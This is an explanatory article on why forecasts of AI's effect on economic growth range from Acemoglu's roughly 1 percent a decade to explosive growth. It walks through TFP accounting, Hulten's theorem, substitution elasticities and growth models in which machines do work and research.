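# Generative AI and Transformative AI in Growth Forecasts: Why Estimates Range from 1 Percent a Decade to Explosive Growth

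## What does a growth forecast for AI measure?

Economists and AI researchers have published very different estimates of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), estimates that it will raise total factor productivity (roughly, how efficiently an economy turns labor and capital into output) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI investment and the resulting automation, world output grows 2 to 20 times faster than its recent average of about 3 percent a year, so a run with growth near 30 percent a year is well within the range.

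These may be answers to different questions, rather than a pessimist's and an optimist's answers to the same one. Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total for productivity, and it counts only what AI adds to the growth that would have happened anyway. The GATE figure is an annual growth rate for total output. The GATE simulation also assumes that machines eventually become able to do every task in the economy, while Acemoglu's estimate does not.

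### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, usually adjusted for inflation. The worldwide sum is gross world product. GDP can rise because more people work, so economists also track productivity, or output per unit of input. The most common measure is labor productivity, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines as GDP per hour of labor. Total factor productivity (TFP) also includes capital, such as machines, buildings and software, among the inputs.

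Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists get it by subtraction, from an identity that splits output growth into its sources:

$$g_{\text{output}} = g_{\text{TFP}} + \alpha\, g_{\text{capital}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{labor}}$$

Each $g$ is a growth rate, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, about a third. TFP growth is what remains after accounting for the other terms, so RAND, a policy research institute, describes it as the "residual". Suppose firms add 3 percent to their capital and total hours worked stay the same. Output and labor productivity both rise by about 1 percent because workers have more equipment for each hour of work, but TFP does not change.

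An economy can grow quickly without TFP growth if its inputs multiply fast enough. In its documentation for the GATE model, for example, Epoch AI treats TFP as a constant, and the fast growth comes from an expanding workforce of "digital workers" running on chips. National accountants would count the chips as capital and might well record part of that growth as TFP. Two forecasters who agreed about the technology could still publish very different numbers if one reported TFP growth and the other output growth.

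### Totals, rates and levels

"AI will add 1 percent" can mean at least three things. Take an economy that produces 100 this year and would grow 2 percent a year without AI.

| What AI does | Growth per year | Output after 10 years | Output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 121.9 | 148.6 |
| Makes output 1 percent higher by year ten, then adds no more | 2.1% for ten years, then 2% | 123.1 | 150.1 |
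| Raises the growth rate by 1 percent | 2.02% | 122.1 | 149.2 |
| Raises the growth rate by 1 percentage point | 3% | 134.4 | 180.6 |

The economy that ends the first decade 1 percent richer has had a level gain, a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. After twenty years it is still only 1 percent ahead of the economy without AI. An extra percentage point of growth compounds, so it puts the economy about 10 percent ahead after one decade and 22 percent ahead after two. Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from the difference between "percent" and "percentage point," since raising a 2 percent growth rate by 1 percent brings it only to 2.02 percent.

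Acemoglu's ceiling of 0.66 percent is a ten-year total. Spread evenly, it comes to less than 0.07 percentage points a year. If output rises by the same percentage as TFP, the example economy would end the decade at 122.7 instead of 121.9. At 30 percent growth a year, it would reach about 1,379.

Most growth changes in living memory fall between these two, much closer to the lower one. The Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) considers a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, sustained for ten years, which would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The paper describes this as substantial but "hardly unprecedented" and compares it with the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004.

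The top end of the range is usually called explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the rate since 1900. At 30 percent, the world economy would double every two or three years, instead of every 20 to 30 years as it does at 3 percent. In their 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu also use a factor of ten but require the faster growth to last at least a decade. Clancy applies the factor to income per person, which has grown about 2 percent a year, so his benchmark is 20 percent. Ten years of growth at that rate would raise income per person as much as about 90 years at 2 percent.

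### Generative, general and transformative AI

Generative AI refers to models that produce text, code, images or other content. In economic writing, the term usually means tools that assist people or take over particular tasks. But the definition does not limit how capable a system can be, so a generative model could in principle meet any of the definitions below.

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what an AI system can do. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines it as the ability to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Some other definitions add physical tasks, which matters a good deal for growth because much of what an economy produces has to be built, moved or repaired.

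Transformative AI is the harder term to define. It goes back to a May 2016 blog post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four definitions, of which Karnofsky's was the earliest, and found all four somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky (2016) offered both a short definition and a longer one. The short one defines transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The longer one lists several ways to qualify, including a test of capability. AI passes this test if it can do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or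 earned more than half of the world's wages. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the longer definition would probably meet the short one, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other.

Later authors developed both versions. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, turned the effects version into a number for a forecast she published in 2020. Her reasoning, as she gave it in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a podcast interview, was that growth rose about tenfold across the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1 percent a year to 1 percent. Growth is now 2 to 3 percent, so transformative AI is AI that could push it to 20 or 30 percent. (She says "could" because the owners might put such systems to other uses, military ones for instance. Her test is what would happen if they sold the systems freely wherever it was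 profitable.)

Under a definition like Cotra's, "transformative AI would bring growth of 20 to 30 percent a year" is true because of what the words mean, like "a drought brings little rain." It is not evidence about what any particular machine would do to the economy. The uncertainty is entirely about whether anyone will build a system that meets the definition.

People who define AI by the same capabilities can still disagree about its effect on growth. Clancy and Besiroglu both considered AI able to do most or all of the tasks that humans now do, but Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent. A RAND analysis compared an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which autonomous AI can replace human workers completely. Annual GDP growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher with autonomous AI, and the median difference was 2.6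 points. Either increase would be enormous by historical standards but would leave annual growth far below 30 percent.

Trammell and Korinek take an approach between the two. They call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital can drive growth on its own. They must then derive how fast the economy grows, which depends on factors such as how much people save and whether land and natural resources run short.

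*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) points out a problem with defining transformative AI by a capability threshold, such as machines being able to do 80 percent of human tasks. The set of human tasks keeps changing, and machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1800. Growth did not explode, because the process took two centuries and people moved on to other work. A threshold therefore needs a baseline year, such as Karnofsky's 2016, and a growth forecast also needs an estimate of how quickly the economy crosses the threshold.

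### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A conditional forecast describes what happens if a stated event occurs, while an unconditional forecast also weighs how likely the event is. Much of the economic writing on transformative AI is conditional by design. The organizers of a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research conference asked contributors to assume that the technology exists and work out the consequences, according to *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Epoch AI likewise labels GATE's results conditional forecasts and warns against taking them for its own view of the future.

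Davidson's work shows how far apart the two kinds of number can be for one person. In a summary that Open Philanthropy published, he put the chance of human-level AI arriving in time to matter for growth this century at more than 30 percent. If it did arrive, he thought the chance of explosive growth was more than one in three. Multiplying the two gives his unconditional figure:

$$0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.10$$

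Davidson gave at least a 10 percent chance to explosive growth by 2100. In the same summary, he gave at least a 25 percent chance to a world economy that by then doubles only about every 50 years, which is growth of about 1.4 percent a year. Someone who asked only for his most likely growth rate could have mistaken him for a skeptic of explosive growth.

Averaging the possible outcomes into a single forecast can also give a growth rate that none of them would produce. For example, if growth has a 10 percent chance of being 30 percent and a 90 percent chance of being 3 percent, the mean is 5.7 percent.

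Acemoglu's estimate is also conditional, though less obviously. He uses existing estimates of which tasks AI can affect and how much it improves productivity on them, so his figure holds if those estimates still describe AI reasonably well over the following ten years.

### How easily one task stands in for another

Suppose AI becomes extremely good at half of a law firm's work, such as drafting documents, but people still have to appear in court. How much more legal work the firm completes depends on how far extra drafting can make up for a shortage of court time. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. A high elasticity means producers switch easily from one input to the other, and an elasticity of zero means they need the two in fixed proportions.

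Start the firm with one unit of drafting, $D$, one unit of court work, $C$, and one unit of output, $Y$. A standard formula for combining them, with $\sigma$ as the elasticity, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}D^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Now let AI multiply the drafting while court work stays where it was.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the drafting | Output with 100 times the drafting |
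|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 |

If the elasticity is below one, the tasks are complements, and more drafting can raise output only up to a limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, that limit is twice the firm's original output. If the elasticity is one or higher, output keeps rising for as long as drafting does.

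The table does not account for the workers who used to draft. If they made up half the staff and all retrain for court, the firm can do twice as much court work, and its output can double even under fixed proportions. Clancy describes the same effect in research, where progress takes half the time if machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half. But the firm can do this only once, because it then has no drafters left to move.

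Economists apply the same measure to capital and labor as a whole. Trammell and Korinek put that elasticity today at one or less, so labor limits how much extra machines can add to output. They call AI transformative if it raises the elasticity above one. In the law firm, that would mean machines that can also appear in court. Drafting and court work could then both rise tenfold, and output would rise tenfold too at every elasticity in the table. GATE relies on the same effect. Its tasks are complements throughout, but growth still takes off as fewer tasks remain that only people can do.

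## What AI do the estimates of about 1 percent assume?

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 1 percent to US GDP over ten years. He derives this from his estimate of 0.66 percent for TFP by allowing for extra investment. He calculated both by multiplying a handful of numbers, most of them from 2023 and 2024 studies of particular AI systems, so those numbers reflect most of his assumptions about AI.

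### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu treats the economy as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. AI can make a task cheaper by taking it over or by helping the person who does it. He calculates how much this raises the productivity of the whole economy with a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one activity becomes slightly more productive, TFP rises by that gain times the activity's share of GDP. For example, if trucking makes up 5 percent of GDP and becomes 2 percent more productive, TFP rises by 0.1 percent.

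With many tasks, the gains add up. Write $\chi(z)$ for the share of GDP that comes from task $z$, and $\pi(z)$ for the productivity gain (or, equivalently for small changes, the cost saving) that AI brings to it. Then

$$d\ln \text{TFP} = \int_0^N \chi(z)\,\pi(z)\,dz$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks. AI leaves most tasks alone, so their gain is zero. If $\bar{\pi}$ is the average saving on the rest, the integral reduces to

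$$\text{TFP gain} = \bar{\pi} \times \text{GDP share of the tasks AI affects}$$

This leaves out many indirect effects. When trucking gets cheaper, firms ship more, some drivers change jobs, and prices change across the economy. But in a competitive economy, workers and machines are already about where they are worth most, so moving one more driver from trucking to warehousing gains almost nothing. A small improvement causes only a few such moves, and their total value is negligible next to the direct gain, but a large improvement causes many moves and changes what each task is worth along the way, so their effects can't be ignored.

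The law firm from the previous section shows the difference. Drafting accounts for half the value of its work, so by Hulten's theorem 1 percent more drafting should raise output by 0.5 percent. The full formula gives that answer to two decimal places whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 or 2. With ten times the drafting, those two elasticities gave 1.8 and 4.3 times the old output. Acemoglu can estimate TFP without knowing how easily one task makes up for another, but only because he expects AI's effect to be small. (He does need the elasticity for wages and investment, and sets it at about 0.5.)

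The theorem also requires competitive markets and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output. His model is static. It compares output with and without a set of improvements, so the result is a gain in the level of output.

### From a fifth of tasks to 0.66 percent

| Input or step | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US labor tasks exposed to AI | 20% | Ratings made with GPT-4 |
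| Share of exposed tasks that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% | A cost study of computer vision |
| GDP share of affected tasks | 4.6% | 20% × 23% |
| Labor cost saving on an affected task | 27% | Experiments on writing and customer support |
| Labor's share of costs in exposed work | 53.5% | US industry accounts, 2018–22 |
| Overall cost saving | 14.4% | 27% × 53.5% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 4.6% × 14.4% |

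To get from TFP to GDP, Acemoglu has to decide how much new capital firms will install. In his simplest case capital grows in step with output. Since capital earns 43 percent of income in US private business, the GDP gain is then the TFP gain divided by 0.57:

$$\frac{0.66}{1 - 0.43} \approx 1.16 \text{ percent}$$

He assumes this modest case because generative AI does not seem to require huge investments by the firms that use it, as opposed to the companies that build and train the models. If investment responds as strongly as it did to earlier automation, his GDP figure rises to 1.56 percent. The extra investment comes out of consumption, so he does not count it as a further gain in welfare.

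### Which systems the inputs describe

The 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They started from O\*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, and had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, classify 19,265 tasks by how far AI could do them. In the version of the index that Acemoglu chose, GPT-4 rated the abilities of a hypothetical "LLM+", the large language models of the day plus software that developers might later build on them and on computer vision. The index gives the proportion of a task's activities that AI might affect, in steps of 25 percentage points. Acemoglu set every task at 50 percent or below to zero, which left 4,089 exposed tasks, and weighted occupations by their total wages.

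So this input anticipates some progress, but mainly better products built around the models of the time rather than much more capable models. Eloundou and colleagues also had a more aggressive measure of what such systems might ultimately do, which Acemoglu ignored because he thought it unlikely to apply in the near future. His cutoff also excludes a task if AI could do exactly half of it, although a slightly better system would make it count.

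The 23 percent figure has the weakest connection to generative AI. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied only computer vision, and estimated that automation would save more than it cost for 23 percent of the tasks exposed to it. Acemoglu applied that percentage to writing, programming and all the other exposed tasks. He admits that this is "not an innocuous step" and explains that he had no comparable estimate for other kinds of AI. The costs could easily differ for generative AI, since a firm can rent one language model and use it for many tasks.

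This figure also leaves out future falls in the price of computing. Acemoglu had a projection that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, but he kept it out of his main estimate because automating a task also requires spending on programming and data. As a check, he tried a scenario from Svanberg and colleagues in which the cost of computer vision falls by 10 percent a year, which raises the profitable share to 30 percent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent.

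Acemoglu got the 27 percent by averaging the results of two studies published in 2023. Noy and Zhang gave people from several white-collar occupations short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let some of them use ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Those people finished 40 percent faster, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed the rollout of a custom AI assistant at a customer service company. Agents with the assistant resolved problems about 14 percent faster, though the best fifth did not improve. Acemoglu used only the gains in speed, not the changes in quality.

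Acemoglu's baseline excludes a larger result from Peng and colleagues (2023), who asked freelance programmers to build a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then based on GPT-3, finished 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu thought the task was too narrow and that Copilot had been unusually well trained for it. If he includes the result, the average labor cost saving rises to 36 percent and the TFP gain to 0.89 percent.

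The estimates assume that the savings don't grow over time, so a worker on an affected task in year ten saves as much as people saved in the experiments with GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries.

Acemoglu calls 0.66 percent an upper bound, but his own checks give higher figures, and making both changes together would give about 1.2 percent. He calls it an upper bound for reasons that are not part of the multiplication. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and he doubts that small and medium-sized firms will catch up quickly. Firms also have to reorganize before a new technology pays off, and one study he cites estimated that this delay lasted 20 years or more for digital technologies. He did not quantify either of these effects, but he did quantify a third concern, that researchers had tested AI only on work that suited it.

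### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple relationship between what one does and whether it works. Examples include boiling an egg and confirming the identity of someone locked out of an account. A standard piece of code either runs or crashes, which gives an AI model a clear signal to learn from.

Acemoglu's example of a hard task is diagnosing a persistent cough. The right answer depends on many interacting facts about the patient, and there is no large, well-kept record of which diagnoses turned out to be correct. An AI system would have to learn mostly from what doctors do. Without a clear measure of success, it could not pick out the best doctors to imitate, so he expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor. Whether a task is hard in this sense has little to do with how difficult people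 find it. People may handle some hard tasks comfortably through intuition and experience, and AI saves the most on easy tasks that are expensive for humans to do.

To sort the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard, a research assistant hand-labeled verbs ("compute" and "transcribe" as easy, "diagnose" and "hire" as hard), 332 broader work activities, and a sample of 500 tasks. A machine-learning model trained on those labels then estimated the probability that each exposed task was easy. The probability was 0.98 for maintaining equipment service records, 0.098 for interviewing credit card applicants, and 0.67 for writing reports or academic papers about climate research. Acemoglu thinks the last figure understates how hard that task will be for AI. Weighted by wages, about 73 percent of exposed work was classified as easy.

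For hard tasks he assumed a labor cost saving of 7 percent, half of what the customer service experiment found. He calls his assumptions here speculative. Hardly anyone had yet applied AI to such tasks, so he had nothing to measure. Multiplying 7 percent by labor's share of costs gives an overall saving of 3.7 percent, and the total becomes

$$0.033 \times 0.144 + 0.013 \times 0.037 \approx 0.0053$$

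or 0.53 percent. (The shares in the formula are rounded.) Dividing by 0.57 again gives the lowest of his main GDP figures, 0.93 percent. With the larger investment response it is 1.4 percent.

The paper discusses the distinction between easy and hard tasks at length, but it changes the result little because it applies only within the 4.6 percent of GDP that AI affects. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the TFP gain would still be 0.48 percent, and if it saved as much as on easy tasks, the gain would return to 0.66 percent. Acemoglu says that only a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizable difference.

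### Other estimates for AI that does part of the work

In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula and estimated a gain ten times as big. MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the two estimates side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
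| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Most of the gap comes from how many tasks AI affects. Aghion and Bunel's first two inputs together imply that AI affects tasks worth 30 percent of GDP, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, a factor of about 6.5. Their saving on each task is only 1.5 times Acemoglu's, and it equals the time that Noy and Zhang's participants saved with GPT-3.5. So a tenfold larger forecast requires AI to be useful, and worth paying for, across much more of the economy, but it doesn't require each use to save more than it did in the 2023 experiments. That could happen if models become more capable or firms find more uses for existing ones.

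The formula has no variable for time, so a forecaster who expects AI to improve must build that improvement into the inputs from the start. Acemoglu does this to a limited extent with the exposure ratings. Neither set of inputs describes a technology that keeps improving during the decade.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework, but assumes that AI affects a wider range of occupations. It estimates the inputs from studies of which tasks AI can help with and from results at businesses that had adopted generative AI, so it too starts from tools already in use. According to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), an investment firm's comparison of forecasts, the projected gain reaches 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055, so the second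 1.5 percent takes about twice as long as the first. That slowdown would be plausible for a technology that gradually spreads through the economy and then has less left to change, but strange for AI that was taking over a growing share of all work.

Goldman Sachs published a much larger forecast in 2023. According to Acemoglu, it predicted a 7 percent rise in world GDP and an extra 1.5 percentage points of US productivity growth a year for a decade. That would leave US productivity about 16 percent higher than otherwise. Acemoglu places Goldman Sachs among the "more grounded" forecasters who still predict big effects, not among those who expect AGI. He puts the McKinsey Global Institute in the same group. It forecast that AI and other automation could add up to 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. If his classification is correct, forecasts differ by a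 factor of more than 20 even among those that assume AI does only part of the work.

### Gains that the estimate leaves out

Besides taking over tasks and helping people with them, AI can raise productivity by improving the machines and software that already do a task. Acemoglu calls this the deepening of automation, and his examples include IT security and inventory control. He leaves it out because generative AI affects different tasks from the ones that robots and older software automated. That is a fair reason to ignore work that machines did before 2023, but not to ignore later improvements in tasks that AI itself takes over. If AI takes over a task in 2027, for example, a better model could do it more cheaply or more accurately by 2030. Such progress would increase the cost saving in his formula, but he holds that saving fixed.

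He also leaves out large effects on science. He mentions Google DeepMind's successes using AI for protein folding and new crystal structures, but writes that large advances of this sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". His model therefore holds two terms for economy-wide improvements constant. This choice matters a great deal because cheaper office work raises output once, whereas faster research could raise it again every year.

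New tasks are the other big omission, and Acemoglu thinks they could matter more than everything he counts. An electrician could use AI to get reliable advice on an unfamiliar fault and take on work that was previously out of reach. Teachers could find out which pupils are stuck on which part of a lesson. He excludes such gains partly because they are hard to measure, but mostly because he thinks the industry is focused on automation and making money from personal data. Better uses might also need new institutions and regulations. Some new tasks could do harm while adding to GDP. He estimates that manipulative social media, digital advertising and the contest between hackers and security firms add 2 percent to GDP and reduce welfare by 0.72 percent, though he calls the calculation very speculative.

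### "All of AI"

Acemoglu writes in a footnote that he considers his numbers "to apply to all of AI", because the same economic forces apply to other types of AI and the exposure ratings already anticipate improvements in several technologies. But elsewhere in the paper he describes the 0.66 percent as a gain over an economy without "the current suite of AI and computer vision advances", which sounds much narrower.

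The two statements are consistent if he expected no other AI to matter much before the mid-2030s. His public explanations support that reading. In Fortune (2024), he described 4.6 percent as the share of US tasks that AI could meaningfully affect within the next decade, without limiting the figure to existing products. In the paper, he says that nobody can completely rule out AI quickly revolutionizing the whole economy, but that there is no evidence of this so far and he does not address it.

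He was more explicit in a July 2026 essay for *The Humanist Review of AI*, published in Chinese translation by 虎嗅网 as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). In it he explains his estimate that AI would replace no more than 5 percent of human work within ten years. He based it on what models could do at the time and on how he thought their abilities would develop through the second half of the 2020s. He expected AI to be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20 percent of the work in the US economy, by the end of the decade. More complex office work would take longer because it needs judgment and social skills, and physical work would have to wait for better robots. He assumed that firms would automate only about a quarter of the 20 percent within ten years, because electricity and computers had spread slowly.

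That last step differs from the one in the paper. The paper's 23 percent is the share of tasks on which AI would pay for itself, while the essay's quarter describes how fast firms adopt what they could already use. The two numbers are nearly equal, but a cheaper and more reliable model would raise the first right away by making more tasks profitable. It would have less effect on the second, because some companies need years to retrain their staff and rearrange their jobs.

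In the essay, Acemoglu forecasts how capable AI will become and, separately, how quickly businesses will use it, so his estimate is hard to treat as a statement about a fixed set of tools. Someone who expects AI to handle complex office work by 2030 disagrees with the first forecast. Someone who accepts that forecast but expects businesses to adopt AI faster would also get a higher estimate, though only up to a point, because the 20 percent figure still limits how much work AI can affect.

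### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu's estimate has barely changed. His April 2024 draft gave a TFP gain of at most 0.71 percent, and the journal version lowered it to 0.66. In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported from an interview that Acemoglu expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent, a GDP gain of 1 to 1.5 percent, and automation of 5 percent of tasks. The 0.55 figure does not exactly match either published number, and the article does not present it as a revision. In November, the MIT Stone Center's calculator still listed his 2024 inputs.

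His description of the technology has changed more. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, slides for a World Bank talk in May, Acemoglu (2026) attributes the 14.4 percent saving to "early generative AI" and adds that advances in AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, have probably made it larger. In the July essay that 虎嗅网 carried, he writes that models have developed far faster than he and many others expected, but that there is a shortage of applications that firms can adopt easily and that transform how they produce things.

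Under his formula, even if AI eliminated labor costs entirely on the affected tasks, TFP would rise by only 2.5 percent (4.6 percent of GDP times labor's 53.5 percent share). A much larger gain would require AI to affect a larger share of tasks, and he remains doubtful that it will. In a *New York Times* conversation from June 2026, which Astrid reprinted, he called it "very unrealistic" that agents would do much of the work while people merely supervised them. Digital Today reported in May that his overall view had changed little in two years.

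He accepts that a different kind of AI would lead to a different estimate. He told Lichtenberg that for huge productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI", and he was skeptical that it was near.

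## What AI do the models of explosive growth assume?

Models of explosive growth assume that AI can do nearly all the work people do and that firms can make more AI by spending money. Acemoglu's calculation assumes neither. Being able to make more AI matters as much as what the AI can do, because an economy can then add workers by investing, just as it adds trucks.

### Growth with a limited supply of workers

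Growth models usually start from a formula such as

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labor, $A$ is TFP and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. Each year the economy saves a fraction $s$ of its output and invests it, and loses a fraction $\delta$ of its capital to wear and obsolescence. Capital therefore grows at the rate

$$g_K = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

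If an economy's capital is worth three years of output, and it saves 25 percent of output and loses 5 percent of its capital a year, its capital grows by 3.3 percent a year. If capital then doubles while the workforce and technology stay the same, output rises by only 26 percent, with $\alpha$ at one-third. Output per unit of capital falls from 0.33 to 0.21, which cuts capital growth to about 0.25 percent a year because nearly all saving now goes into replacing old equipment.

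Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more good laptops around the world. At first people get more done, but eventually nobody is left to use the next laptop. When machines need people to use them, saving alone can't sustain growth, so long-run growth depends on more workers and better technology. Before about 1880, extra output brought extra workers, because more food meant more people. Since then, people in developed countries have had fewer children as they have grown richer.

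### Workers that firms can build

Suppose that firms can buy machine workers, each of which does the work of an average person and costs $c$. Let $Z$ be the value of all capital, counting machine workers as well as ordinary equipment. People soon become a small part of the workforce, so the derivation can leave them out. Firms get the most output by putting a share $\alpha$ of $Z$ into equipment and the rest into machine workers, which gives

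$$Y = A\,(\alpha Z)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)Z}{c}\right)^{1-\alpha} = BZ, \qquad B = A\,\alpha^{\alpha}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{c}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponents on $Z$ add up to one, so doubling $Z$ doubles output. Each unit of capital goes on producing $B$ however much capital there is, and both capital and output grow at

$$g = sB - \delta$$

As before, this is the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. But $B$ doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so growth can continue at the same rate forever without population growth or new technology.

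That rate depends heavily on the cost of a machine worker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, started from a published best guess that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and calculated that AI chips at the prices of the time could match it for about $15,000. If labor earns 70 percent of income and the saving rate is 20 percent, that is almost exactly the highest cost at which growth reaches 30 percent a year.

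Their figures imply a strange economy. Firms put 70 percent of their investment into machine workers, so each $15,000 worker comes with only about $6,400 of other equipment. An American worker has roughly $420,000 of capital to work with. The poorly equipped machine worker produces only about $32,000 a year, but it and its equipment cost just $21,400. Each dollar of capital therefore produces $1.50 a year, and growth is

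$$0.20 \times 1.50 - \delta = 30\% - \delta$$

Erdil and Besiroglu treat depreciation as negligible, which raises their growth estimate. If capital wore out at 30 percent a year, growth would fall from 30 percent to zero. They point out that doubling the saving rate to 40 percent would bring growth back to 30 percent, and that some East Asian countries have saved that much. Their cost estimate assumes each chip runs for three years, so heavy depreciation is quite possible.

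The result also depends on how many operations a brain does, which is very uncertain. If it does ten times as many as assumed, a machine worker costs $150,000, and growth before depreciation falls to 6 percent. The price of computing was halving about every 2.5 years, so at that rate a delay of about eight years would make up the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots, which are harder to account for, out of the calculation, but mention that an industrial spot-welding robot cost about $100,000. If every machine worker needed one, growth before depreciation would be about 7 percent. They don't strongly endorse the calculation, but treat it as evidence that growth could be explosive even if technology stood still.

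### When machines also do the research

Research can turn this fast but steady growth into growth that speeds up. A common equation for the production of ideas is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{-\phi}R^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, $R$ is research effort, and $k$ is a constant. More researchers produce more ideas, but $\lambda$ is usually below one because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The term $A^{-\phi}$ makes each further percentage gain harder to find as technology advances.

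For technology to grow at a steady rate, research effort $R$ must grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. Technology then grows at $\lambda/\phi$ times the rate of research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu take a ratio of about 0.32 for the US economy from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, if research effort grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 0.32 percent. With human researchers, growth is therefore modest and slows when population growth slows.

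If machines can do research, effort can grow along with output. Write output as $Y = AK^{\beta}$, where $K$ now includes the machine workers, and suppose that capital and research effort both grow at the same rate as output, $g$. Technology then contributes $0.32g$ to output growth, and capital contributes $\beta g$. If the two add up to more than $g$, output grows faster than the inputs that produced it, and investing it makes the inputs grow faster too. Growth therefore accelerates if

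$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

In the economy with machine workers, doubling all the capital doubled output, so $\beta$ is 1 and the sum is 1.32. If only ordinary capital can accumulate, $\beta$ is about one-third, and the sum is well below one. The threshold for $\beta$ is 0.68, so $\beta$ can exceed it even if output depends somewhat on land or other inputs that firms can't make more of.

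In this model, growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite on a particular date, so the equations must stop being accurate before then. Davidson replies that economists only apply a model within some range, and that this one could still be informative well before it breaks down.

His main evidence that the feedback is real comes from history. By his figures, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. He argues that more ideas raised output, which supported more people, who had more ideas, until falling birth rates broke the loop. In his account, AI that could replace human workers would restore it. He cites a 1993 study by Michael Kremer, who compared five regions long isolated from one another. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE.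 But five regions are a small sample, and data on ancient output are poor. David Roodman built a model of this feedback and found that it did not predict how quickly growth rose around the industrial revolution. Many economists instead attribute the rise to a single structural change at that time, which would leave less reason to expect the same loop to accelerate growth again.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models, even without automated research. They are less sure about automating research alone, which would speed up the shift to faster growth but might not be enough to cause it.

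### AI that improves AI

Several recent models cover the case where AI takes over the research that produces better AI. In the simplest version that Epoch AI describes, better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Because the stock of chips is fixed, $\lambda/\phi$ has to exceed one without any contribution from $\beta$. The returns to research on algorithms would need to be at least three times Bloom's figure for the whole economy. Researchers can check this by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the inputs to that research have grown.

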